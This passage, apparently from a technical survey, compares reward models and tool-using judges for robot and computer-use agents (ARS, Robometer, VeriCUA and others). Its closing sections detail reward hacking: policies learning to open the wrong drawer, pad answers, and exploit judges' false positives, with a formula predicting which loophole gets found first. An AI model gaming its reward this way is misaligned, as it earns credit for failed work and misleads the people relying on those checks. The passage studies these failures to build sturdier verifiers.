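*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found a related weakness. A control that ignored the video and used only elapsed time had a perfect value-order correlation of 1.000. Robometer scored 0.832 on that measure, but only 0.214 at detecting moments when the robot lost progress. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed losses and false alarms. The best evaluator at detection, a general model from OpenAI, scored 0.366. The study did not test ARS.

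### Auditing Robometer's curves

ARS can also start from another model's progress curve, inspect the doubtful parts and redraw them. When it audited Robometer's curves, false-progress suppression rose from 0.240 to 0.915, while the value-order correlation stayed high. An agent can therefore correct the estimates of a faster static model.

The audited curves were no better than those ARS drew without Robometer, so Robometer's estimates added no measurable benefit on this test. The combination would be more useful if it saved work, for example by sending only suspicious curves to the agent, but Hu and colleagues audited every curve and did not report what the audits cost. They also suggest, but did not try, training a fast reward model on progress labels from ARS, much as the *Skywork-Reward-V2* team used tools during labelling.

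### Choosing which actions to imitate

Hu and colleagues used the progress curves to select data for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. For a segment of H actions starting at frame t, they calculated

change in progress = p(t + H) − p(t)

In the simplest version, a segment enters the training set only if this change is positive. The size of the increase doesn't matter. If progress is 0.20 at frame 60 and 0.26 at frame 70, the ten actions between them stay in the training set. If the robot then switches the burner off and progress drops to 0.10, that segment is excluded.

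The simulation test used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step household tasks. The researchers collected 4,096 recordings from one policy, 46% of them failures. They filtered the recordings with each reward separately and trained the same pretrained robot policy, π0.5, on what remained. Segments were ten actions long, and the success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | Success (%) | Segments kept (%) |
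|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 44.2 | 100.0 |
| Segments chosen by Robometer | 46.8 | 89.5 |
| Segments chosen by TOPReward | 47.6 | 67.9 |
| Segments chosen by ARS | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Successful recordings only, no other filter | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Segments chosen by ARS, told which recordings succeeded | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Segments chosen using the simulator's internal state | 66.5 | 57.2 |

ARS beat unfiltered imitation by 13.7 points and TOPReward, the strongest competing reward, by 10.3. TOPReward kept almost the same share of segments as ARS, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between them.

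Keeping only the successful recordings is a stronger baseline. It needs no reward model, only a yes-or-no label for whether each recording succeeded, yet it beat every reward tested except ARS. ARS beat it by 5.3 points without using those labels and by 9.6 points with them.

These success rates come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same tests that produced the final scores. At the last checkpoint, ARS reached 51.6%, 11.5 points above unfiltered imitation and 9.5 above Robometer.

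The set-up may also have put Robometer at a disadvantage. It made eight predictions per recording, and Hu and colleagues interpolated between them. The recordings averaged 390 frames, so the predictions were about 55 frames apart, too far to tell one ten-action segment from the next. Hu and colleagues also tried sliding windows and more input frames, but neither helped. They do not report trying the denser method that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe, which reruns the model for each frame on the recording up to that point.

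Robometer may be better suited to choosing whole recordings. In the tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, tasks were fully completed about twice as often in the 10% of recordings it ranked highest as in a random selection.

### Fastening screws on a washing machine

The real-robot test took place in a laboratory replica of a washing-machine assembly line. The robot had to fasten three screws on a rear panel, and a trial counted as a success only if a person confirmed that all three were fastened. The training data was 2,574 demonstrations and 3,092 recordings of earlier attempts by robot policies.

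Hu and colleagues used a stricter selection rule here. They divided progress into eight bands and kept the 30% of 50-action segments with the largest increases in each band, so that the selected segments would not come mostly from stages with large increases. They kept every demonstration in the training set.

| Training data | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and all robot attempts | 50.5 |
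| Demonstrations only | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and segments chosen by ARS | 72.0 |
| Demonstrations and segments chosen by ARS with visual references | 81.5 |

Adding all the robot attempts made the policy worse, but adding the selected segments made it much better. The visual references were three captioned images showing a tool engaging a screw, a fully tightened screw and a stalled attempt. They probably helped because a short instruction does not describe what a properly tightened screw looks like. Telling ARS which attempts had succeeded raised the result to 84.0%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

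Each policy was tested in 200 trials but trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The test also didn't include another reward model or a policy trained only on the successful attempts. It shows that selection with ARS worked on a difficult industrial task, but a simpler filter might also have worked.

### The model, the workflow and the cost

Much of ARS's lead could come from its general model, Qwen3.6-27B, which is far larger than Robometer. Hu and colleagues kept that model while removing parts of the workflow, and gave every version the full video at the start. The token counts are averages per LIBERO-Long recording and include text and images that the model read more than once.

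| Version | False progress suppressed, short clips | LIBERO-Long success (%) | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closer inspection or verification | 0.915 | 45.4 | 7.3 | 243,000 |
| Closer inspection only | 0.916 | 52.3 | 10.2 | 413,000 |
| Inspection and verification by one agent | 0.913 | 51.8 | 19.0 | 1,097,000 |
| Full ARS, with two agents | 0.918 | 57.9 | 24.9 | 981,000 |

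Closer inspection made almost no difference on the wrong-object clips, which average 32 frames. Even with a single prompt, the same model suppressed 0.900 of false progress, though its value-order correlation was only 0.637. The tools therefore explain little of the large lead over Robometer on that test.

Model size mattered more. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ARS's suppression fell from 0.918 to 0.625, still well above Robometer's 0.240. Robometer is built on an older model that could not complete the ARS workflow in any run, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the workflow from that of the model.

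On the long recordings, the 27-billion-parameter model without inspection or verification produced a policy slightly worse than Robometer's. Adding closer inspection raised success by 6.9 points. Having the same agent verify its own work brought no further gain, but using a separate agent raised success by another 5.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this gain to the separate verifier starting fresh, with less earlier material in its context. The two-agent version also wrote about 40% more text than the single agent, so extra reasoning may have contributed.

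Full ARS read 981,000 tokens per recording and generated about 21,000. Across all 4,096 recordings, it read roughly four billion tokens. TOPReward read nearly three times as many, because it queried its model again for every frame, but it generated no reasoning. Robometer needs only one pass over eight frames. The paper gives no running times.

This much computation may be acceptable when ARS is run once to clean a dataset, but GRPO would repeat it at every step. With 256 rollouts of similar length, ARS would generate about 5.4 million tokens per step, two and a half times as many as AgentV-RL's two agents. ARS also uses later frames to determine what happened earlier, so it cannot reward a robot while the robot is still acting.

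### A policy that can learn from the reward's mistakes

Filtering fixed recordings, like best-of-N sampling, is a weak test of a reward because no policy adapts to the reward's errors. According to *No Free Checker*, scoring errors average out over a fixed dataset, but a single exploitable error can make a reward unusable for training. Hu and colleagues did not train a policy directly on ARS's scores.

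Robometer's results on this harder test are mixed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used its success score to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
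| Task completion measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Checking Robometer's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because it separated successes from failures well overall. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low. But attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as successes at 0.64 and far above the overall average of 0.32. Training favours attempts that score above average, so it reinforced opening the wrong drawer along with completing the task.

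The same behavior appeared on a physical robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% after training.

Luo and colleagues found a way to fix the problem while still using Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. Rendering the images again, like a tool call, adds evidence that the original recording lacks, but it follows a fixed procedure and requires a simulator.

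The paper also proposes a check to run before training. The untrained policy makes a few hundred attempts, and the developer compares the reward for wrong-object failures with the average reward for the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the paper's studies.

ARS might pass this test, since its progress estimates rarely rose under the wrong instruction. But the test covers only that one known failure, and a policy might still learn to exploit smaller mistakes. For example, ARS gave credit for grasping the stove knob ten frames before the robot had hold of it.

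## Inspecting a computer after an agent has used it: VeriCUA

The files and settings an agent changes on a computer remain after it finishes, so a judge can check them directly instead of relying on a recording. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide what to inspect on the computer and when it has seen enough. They then used its verdicts to train a policy, in this case a computer-use agent, which is a vision-language model that looks at the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes. This is a harder test of the judge than the data filtering that Hu and colleagues tried with ARS.

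### What screenshots leave out

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, comes with a test script for each task. The script is a verifiable reward because it can read a file or setting directly, but somebody has to write one for every new task. A passive judge avoids that work. It is a vision-language model that decides from the recorded screenshots whether the policy succeeded.

The screen may not show whether a task succeeded, however. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds checking programs for desktop software, notes that many success conditions are hidden in an application's internal state. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a policy updated a spreadsheet with a typed command, but the open window did not refresh. A passive judge saw the old values and reported a failure, although the file was correct. In the other, a screenshot of the media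 player VLC showed the current interface mode but not whether the program had saved it as a setting. That information was in the configuration file.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since an unsaved document can look finished on screen.

### From ProRe to Interactive Reward Agent

In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a general language model planned the inspection and a separate agent carried it out on the device. If the task was to take two photos, the agent opened the gallery and looked for new ones. The language model then compared the agent's findings with a summary of what the policy had done.

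Inspecting a device is usually easier than completing a task on it. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of inspections but only 53.6% of tasks, and inspections took fewer than half as many steps. But inspection helped little without a plan. When Dai and colleagues added inspections based on a generic question, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. Failed attempts that were wrongly accepted fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all attempts, but successful attempts that were wrongly rejected rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Better-planned inspections, a structured comparison of the findings and repeated checks raised accuracy to 94.8%.

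*Agentic Reward Modeling: Verifying GUI Agent via Progressive Trajectory-Grounded Interaction* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, in which a judge starts with the evidence that is easiest to get. The judge looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the policy's actions, then at earlier screenshots if it needs them. It runs commands or operates the computer only if it is still unsure. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, VAGEN's verdicts matched those of OSWorld's scripts on 83.1% of attempts, compared with 78.5% without the tools for operating the computer.

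Cui and colleagues also trained a policy with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic tasks. Before training, it solved about 81 of 361 OSWorld tasks (22.4%). Training with ProRe's verdicts raised this to about 110, and training with VAGEN's raised it to about 124. None of the passive judges in the comparison produced a better policy than ProRe.

Interactive Reward Agent (IRA) first lists the conditions for success, then tests each one with system commands, application-specific tools or mouse clicks. Its reward is the share of conditions that hold. With GPT-5.5, IRA agreed with test scripts on 86.9% of 321 attempts, compared with 78.5% when the same model was given only the first and last screenshots. IRA used about 20 times as many tokens on average.

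Shi and colleagues trained one policy with IRA as the reward and another with the scripts. The first solved 34.0% of OSWorld tasks and the second 34.9%, so IRA was nearly as useful as the scripts. But the paper does not report the policy's success rate before training, so the size of either improvement is unknown.

All three systems use prompted judges, and weaker models can struggle with the freedom this gives them. When Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it agreed with OSWorld's tests 65.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for ZeroGUI, a passive judge, using the same model. An untrained judge can misuse a live computer, much as the untrained Qwen judge in the TIR-Judge experiments misused a code interpreter.

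### How VeriCUA divides the work

VeriCUA has two parts, a Judge and a Probe, which run after the policy has finished. The Judge is a small vision-language model, with 4 billion parameters in the main version, and is updated during training. The Probe is a separate model that operates the computer, and its weights stay frozen.

1. The Judge reads the task, the policy's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
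2. If every check is satisfied, the Judge reports success. If any check is violated, it reports failure. Either verdict ends the inspection.
3. Otherwise, the Probe receives the unresolved checks and operates the live computer for up to 15 steps. It returns a new status for the checks it could settle, with screenshots as evidence.
4. The Judge reviews the evidence and decides again. It can call the Probe at most twice.

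The Judge does not see the Probe's whole session, which keeps its input short. The Judge is also instructed to accept the Probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, so a mistake by the Probe can go uncorrected and make the reward wrong.

Keeping the Probe frozen means any improvement during training comes from the Judge. It also lets developers replace the Probe later. With Probes of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, the trained Judge's agreement with OSWorld's tests stayed between 82.0% and 82.7%.

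### One slide with missing notes

In one of the paper's examples, the task requires speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, used as an untrained Judge, prompted the Probe to make a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained Judge prompted the Probe only to find a slide with missing notes. The Probe found one, which was enough to prove that the policy had failed.

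Suppose the presentation has 20 slides and the sixth has no notes. At one step per slide, checking them all would take at least 20 steps, more than the Probe can take in one round. A search for a slide without notes could stop at the sixth.

The shortcut works only for failures. If all 20 slides had notes, the Judge would need evidence about every slide before reporting success. A search for empty sections would also miss a slide with the wrong notes.

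The wording of a check matters too. In another example, the Judge has to find out whether a presentation setting called Presenter Console is off. An untrained Judge named only the setting, and the Probe failed to find it in nine steps. The trained Judge also gave the setting's location, under Tools and then Options, and the Probe found it in two steps.

### Why each end state allows only one attempt

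GRPO needs several rollouts that start from the same point. This is easy for the policy because the software can reset the computer to the start of the task. But the Judge starts from whatever state the policy left behind. Repeating the policy's clicks may not recreate that state, and two states with matching screenshots can still differ, for example in an unsaved edit. The Probe may also change the state during the first inspection.

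Wang and colleagues therefore collect one judgement per end state and compare it with judgements of other end states in the same training batch. They use a method called REINFORCE++, which calculates

advantage = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Suppose four judgements earn rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and −0.7. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.70 gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71, +0.28 and −1.71. The update excludes the Probe's output, just as TIR-Judge's update excludes the interpreter's output.

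The drawback is that end states differ in how hard they are to judge, whereas the rollouts in a GRPO group share one task. The Judge can therefore get a high advantage for ordinary work when a failure is obvious. This should average out over many batches, but it makes each update noisier.

Saving copies of the machine can remove the limit. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a different verifier with the same name. They saved the end state of an emulated Android phone and could restore it in about 15 seconds, so they could check the same state repeatedly. Cui and colleagues think this approach is too slow and takes too much storage for desktop computers.

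### A reward for knowing when to stop

With only one judgement per end state, there is no second one to show whether the Probe was necessary. Wang and colleagues build this consideration into the reward instead:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The table implies a rule for when probing pays. Let p be the Judge's chance of being right if it gives a verdict now, and q its chance after probing. If it reaches a verdict either way, its expected rewards are

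- without the Probe, p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
- with the Probe, 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

If probing would make the Judge right 90% of the time, it raises the expected reward only when p is below about 0.76. Once p exceeds 0.82, probing does not raise it even if it would remove all doubt. The reward therefore encourages the Judge to skip the Probe and accept an error risk of up to 18%. But a Judge that is only guessing (p = 0.5) has a higher expected reward if it calls the Probe first, even if the Probe finds nothing useful.

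Before this stage, the Judge learned to imitate about 1,270 judgements with correct verdicts from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. Imitation brought most of the improvement. On OSWorld, the 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement with the tests rose from 73.73% to 79.41% after imitation and to 82.00% after reinforcement learning.

### Agreement with executable tests

Wang and colleagues tested each judge on 414 attempts from OSWorld, 100 from the phone benchmark MobileWorld and 100 from the web benchmark WebArena-Verified. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched the benchmarks' own tests, averaged over four judgements of each attempt, except for ZeroGUI, which takes a majority vote of four. The last column gives each benchmark equal weight.

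| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, passive, 4 billion parameters | 71.50 | 73.00 | 51.00 | 65.17 |
| Prompted, 4 billion | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| Prompted Kimi-K2.6 | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| GPT-5.4 with two written examples | 81.40 | 66.25 | 58.50 | 68.72 |
| VeriCUA-1B, trained | 77.11 | 75.50 | 62.25 | 71.62 |
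| VeriCUA-4B, trained | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

The prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged between 68% and 70%, while the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge reached 74.08%. The trained Judge used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 given two examples, depending on the benchmark. This count excludes the tokens that the Judges used.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a good checking strategy matters more than model size, but the averages support this less than they seem to. On OSWorld, the larger model was a much better prompted judge than the smaller one, and GPT-5.4 practically tied with the trained Judge. VeriCUA's higher average comes mainly from the phone tasks, where GPT-5.4 did worse than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Still, a small model that matches GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks and that developers can run themselves is useful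 when every rollout needs a score.

The Judge wasn't trained on phone or web tasks, so those results test whether its strategy transfers. On MobileWorld, training raised agreement by four points, or 16 of the 400 judgements. On the web tasks, it raised agreement by only 1.25 points, or five judgements, and no judge reached 63% agreement. The smaller models improved much more on the web tasks, but they started lower. The 1-billion-parameter Judge went from 40.5% to 62.25%.

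To measure the value of live evidence, Wang and colleagues limited how often the trained Judge could call the Probe on OSWorld. The Judge's verdicts agreed with the test 74.09% of the time with no probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds, and most of the gain came from the first round. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which never counts an unresolved verdict as a match. A Judge that has learned to request evidence therefore loses points when it cannot get any.

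The tests also included only attempts that gave the same outcome and similar final screens in six reruns, so the results may not hold for less predictable end states.

### Whether inspection changes the evidence

A judge that clicks through a program can alter what it is supposed to inspect. In one of IRA's published runs, the judge had to read a receipt saved as an image. It double-clicked in the wrong place, tried again, pressed Enter and then Escape, and finally opened the image with a command. These mistakes did no harm, but a stray key press in an open document could change its contents.

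Shi and colleagues ran the test scripts after each judge had finished, which gives some idea of the risk. After the passive judges, which touch nothing, 171 of the 321 end states passed. After IRA, between 152 and 164 passed, depending on its underlying model. IRA may have spoiled some successful attempts, although small differences between replays could also explain the drop. This way of testing can also hide the damage, because if a judge breaks a file and then reports failure, the script fails too and the verdict matches its result.

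VeriCUA's training avoids that problem by recording the true outcome before the Probe starts. If the Probe breaks something and the Judge reports failure as a result, the verdict counts as wrong. The Probe's instructions forbid it from saving, deleting or editing anything, but Wang and colleagues describe no technical barrier that would prevent this.

When Cui and colleagues had VAGEN inspect the same computer several times, they also relied on instructions, backed by a second language-model check, to prevent damaging changes. Removing this restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, so such changes were probably rare.

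Sun and colleagues use a stricter safeguard. On a live machine, their verifier can use only a fixed list of reading operations, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot. The software also compares the data before and after the inspection. The list doesn't include mouse clicks, so the verifier might miss a setting that appears only inside an application's menus.

### Training a policy on passive, prompted and trained rewards

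Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. They trained on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve one application and tested on another 74 held-out tasks that each involve several. They measured Pass@4, which counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

With the trained VeriCUA reward, Pass@4 rose from 43.93% to 47.14% overall and from 17.57% to 22.97% on the held-out tasks. The table gives these results as numbers of tasks.

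| Reward used in training | All 280 tasks | 206 training tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 123 | 110 | 13 |
| ZeroGUI, passive | 127 | 112 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, prompted | 128 | 113 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained | 132 | 115 | 17 |

The trained reward gave the best results on both sets of tasks, but its overall lead was only four tasks over the prompted version and five over the passive judge. The 5.4-point gain on the held-out tasks is four more solved tasks, two more than with either of the other rewards. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. It also includes no policy trained on OSWorld's own scripts, which would show how much a more accurate reward could have added.

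The held-out tasks may not have been new to the Judge. Its training set contained 280 OSWorld tasks, the same number as the policy's training and test tasks combined. If these were the same tasks, the Judge had already been trained on attempts at the policy's test tasks.

Live inspection probably played a small part in these results. During policy training, the trained Judge tried to use the Probe in only 4.28% of cases, so nearly all of its rewards depended on the recording alone. The trained reward's lead over the passive one may therefore come mostly from better reading of screenshots. Probing had a larger effect on the OSWorld test, where it improved agreement by almost eight points and so must have affected at least that share of judgements.

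### Failures that earned a reward

Wang and colleagues also compared the verdicts given during policy training with the results of OSWorld's tests. The trained verifier's verdicts matched the tests 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the prompted version. The trained verifier also wrongly rejected fewer successes, with a false-negative rate of 4.6% compared with 10.0%, and left fewer verdicts unresolved (0.4% compared with 1.9%).

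The paper does not give the false-positive rate, although every false positive is a shortcut that the policy can exploit, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out. The published figures do allow a minimum estimate. Any disagreement that was neither a rejected success nor an unresolved verdict must have been an accepted failure:

- trained, 100 − 81.4 − 4.6 − 0.4 = 13.6% of all attempts
- prompted, 100 − 77.8 − 10.0 − 1.9 = 10.3% of all attempts

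The true shares are higher if the false-negative rates are calculated only over successful attempts, as is usual. The figures therefore don't show which verifier accepted more failures, and training may have made the Judge more lenient. The false-positive rate is higher still, because its denominator includes only failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed, the trained verifier accepted at least 27% of those failures.

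Some of these apparent failures may have been successes that the scripts rejected. Cui and colleagues had two people review the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that OSWorld's scripts had marked as failures. Both reviewers judged 34 of about 159 to be successful. In one, the agent had changed Chrome's language with a command instead of through the menus, which the script did not allow for. With the corrected labels, VAGEN's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.9%.

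The trained verifier's lead in agreement over the prompted one shrank slightly, from 4.2 points in the first half of policy training to 3.2 in the second. But overall agreement can hide a growing exploit, because a fall in rejected successes can offset a rise in accepted failures. Wang and colleagues do not report how the number of accepted failures changed during training.

Other verifiers accept fewer failures in tests on finished attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a false-positive rate near zero for its Universal Verifier, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. It attributes the improvement mainly to the verifier's design, because the earlier judges improved only modestly when given the same language model.

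Sun and colleagues' verifier can decline to give a verdict when the evidence is insufficient, and their evaluation counts such cases as failures. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, while a judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted 27.9%. About 18 of the verifier's 28 false positives were attempts that the official test had wrongly failed. The verifier's caution also made it recognize fewer successful attempts, 71.3% compared with the screenshot judge's 75.0%.

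## What reinforcement learning against AI judges shows about reward hacking

The VeriCUA results do not show whether the policy earned more rewards for failed tasks as training went on. Researchers have tracked this more closely with judges that use no tools, by scoring the policy's outputs throughout training both with the judge that supplies the reward and with a stronger judge or against a known answer.

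### A weaker and a stronger verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A language model called the training verifier judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited.

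The researchers trained with two different verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers with the same rubrics, but the researchers did not use its judgements in training.

They measured hacking with an exploitation rate based on what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a doubtful credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

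| Measure | GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, medical policy | peaked at 0.293 | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

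HealthBench is an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weaker verifier reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training. The weaker verifier's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not show the decline.

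Tests before training understated the difference between the verifiers. On the untrained policy's answers, the weaker verifier wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. Across the training runs, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. Both verifiers made much the same kinds of mistakes. They credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some parts, counted a point that the answer never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one.

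Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods converge as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weaker verifier, they stopped converging midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

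The experiment compared two verifiers of different strength, neither of which used tools. A tool might help by making a verifier stronger, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting. The panel consists of language models too, although it agreed with human experts about as well as such experts usually agree with one another.

### What the rubric leaves out

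A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Panel members preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

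The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material. HealthBench's rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, so a rising HealthBench score does not rule out this kind of hacking.

Rewards for factual accuracy have a similar weakness. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a policy rewarded only for factuality won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, partly because some of its facts were barely relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4% and kept most of the accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that another method, FactGRPO, gave higher rewards to answers padded with supported but irrelevant claims. A search engine may help a judge check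 each claim, but it cannot correct a reward that favors padded answers.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because known answers can replace the panel. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The first two columns compare the start of training with step 150 on held-out problems, and the last compares the start with the average over steps 101 to 150 of training.

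| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Answers correct (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 45 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 16 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 28 → 76 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 27 → 89 |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to exploit. But the Llama and OLMo judges did much worse than the Qwen judge of similar size, so size alone did not guarantee robustness. By the end of training, even that Qwen judge accepted nearly half of all wrong answers, three times the share at the start. A false-positive rate measured before training can therefore greatly underestimate the rate after it.

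The flat accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge is not by itself evidence against the judge, because the same small policy also did not improve detectably when Wang rewarded it for known correct answers. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when trained on known answers, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than four points at any stage.

In Wang's results, the judge's own accuracy was a better guide to how badly a policy eventually fooled it than how far the judge's ability exceeded the policy's. Some researchers expect hacking to depend on that gap in ability, but the 3-billion-parameter judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner by the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was by the larger policy, even though the gap was larger in the first pairing. The 12 pairings of policy and judge were too few to separate the two explanations.

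In one solution the strongest judge wrongly accepted, every step was right except the final addition. A calculator would have exposed the mistake if the judge had chosen to use one. Tools are best suited to catching errors like this, but Wang did not test judges with tools.

### Predicting which error a policy exploits first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first by calculating

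exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

A pattern here is a type of response that makes no real attempt at the problem but that some judges mark as correct. A pattern's exposure is the average number of these responses rewarded per step at the start of training. Exposure is low if the policy rarely produces the pattern or the judge rarely accepts it.

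Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that earlier research had described. On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on data that included the patterns at controlled rates, from 0.3% to 4% each, before training it with GRPO on mathematics problems. Seven judges took turns as the only source of reward, each comparing the policy's answer with the correct one.

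The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. It started with the pattern that had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and with the pattern it produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted the correct one in all six.

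A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge marked 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was less accurate, at 93.3%, but it accepted the 14 patterns less often, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs. A much larger judge, with 35 billion parameters, was vulnerable to essentially one of the patterns, but it accepted that one on 85% of problems.

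### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved just once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns on these problems and in none of the 12 runs on problems the policy usually solved.

GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain the difference. In a group of eight, an accepted response receives the advantage

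√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Suppose a policy fails an entire group honestly, but the judge accepts one worthless response. Then q is 1/8 and that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. On an easier problem, with four correct responses and one accepted exploit, q is 5/8 and the exploit gets only 0.7. Early in the hard runs, an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times the advantage that it earned in the easy ones.

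This creates an awkward choice for developers. Hard tasks offer the most room for improvement, but they also magnify the judge's false positives.

### What a lower false-positive rate buys

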